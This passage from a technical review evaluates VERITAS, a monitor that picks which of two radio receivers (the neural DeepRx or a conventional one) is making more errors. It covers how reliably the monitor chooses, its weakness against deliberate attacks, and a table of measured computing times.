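VERITAS then estimates which receiver is making more errors, without needing the true bits. It counts the bits to which each receiver gives a probability between 10% and 90%, and picks the receiver with more of these uncertain bits. This was right for 86% to 95% of radio frames, depending on what had changed. Most mistakes occurred when the two receivers' error rates were close.

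The rule would be risky under attack. An LLR of 7.2 counts as certain whether it is right or wrong, so an attack that made DeepRx confidently wrong could also make it look like the better receiver. The monitor might not raise an alarm if the attacker didn't interfere with the pilots or transmitted for only a few milliseconds. Soltani and colleagues tested changes in the channel but not deliberate attacks.

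The table shows the measured computing times. Elnashar's times are per one-millisecond slot on a fast desktop processor and an older graphics card. The VERITAS time is per 30 milliseconds of signal.

| Step | Processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRx | 72.1 ms | 24.1 ms |
| Conventional receiver | 3.7 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Disagreement detector | 0.14 ms | 0.18 ms |
| Confidence detector | 0.35 ms | 0.78 ms |
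| LDPC decoding | 9.1 ms | 8.5 ms |
| VERITAS monitor | 1.13 ms, using both | 1.13 ms, using both |

The combined receiver increases the total time per slot from 81.2 to 85.1 ms on the processor, which is consistent with Elnashar's figure of under 5% for both machines. On the graphics card, the time increases from 32.6 to 46.0 ms, or 41%, unless the two receivers run at the same time. The detectors take little time, and most of the extra delay comes from the conventional receiver.

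A base station could save time by decoding the conventional receiver's LLRs only when DeepRx's block fails its checksum. If 1% of blocks fail, the second decoding adds less than 0.1 ms per slot on average. An attack that makes every DeepRx block fail raises the added time to the full 8.5 ms in every slot.
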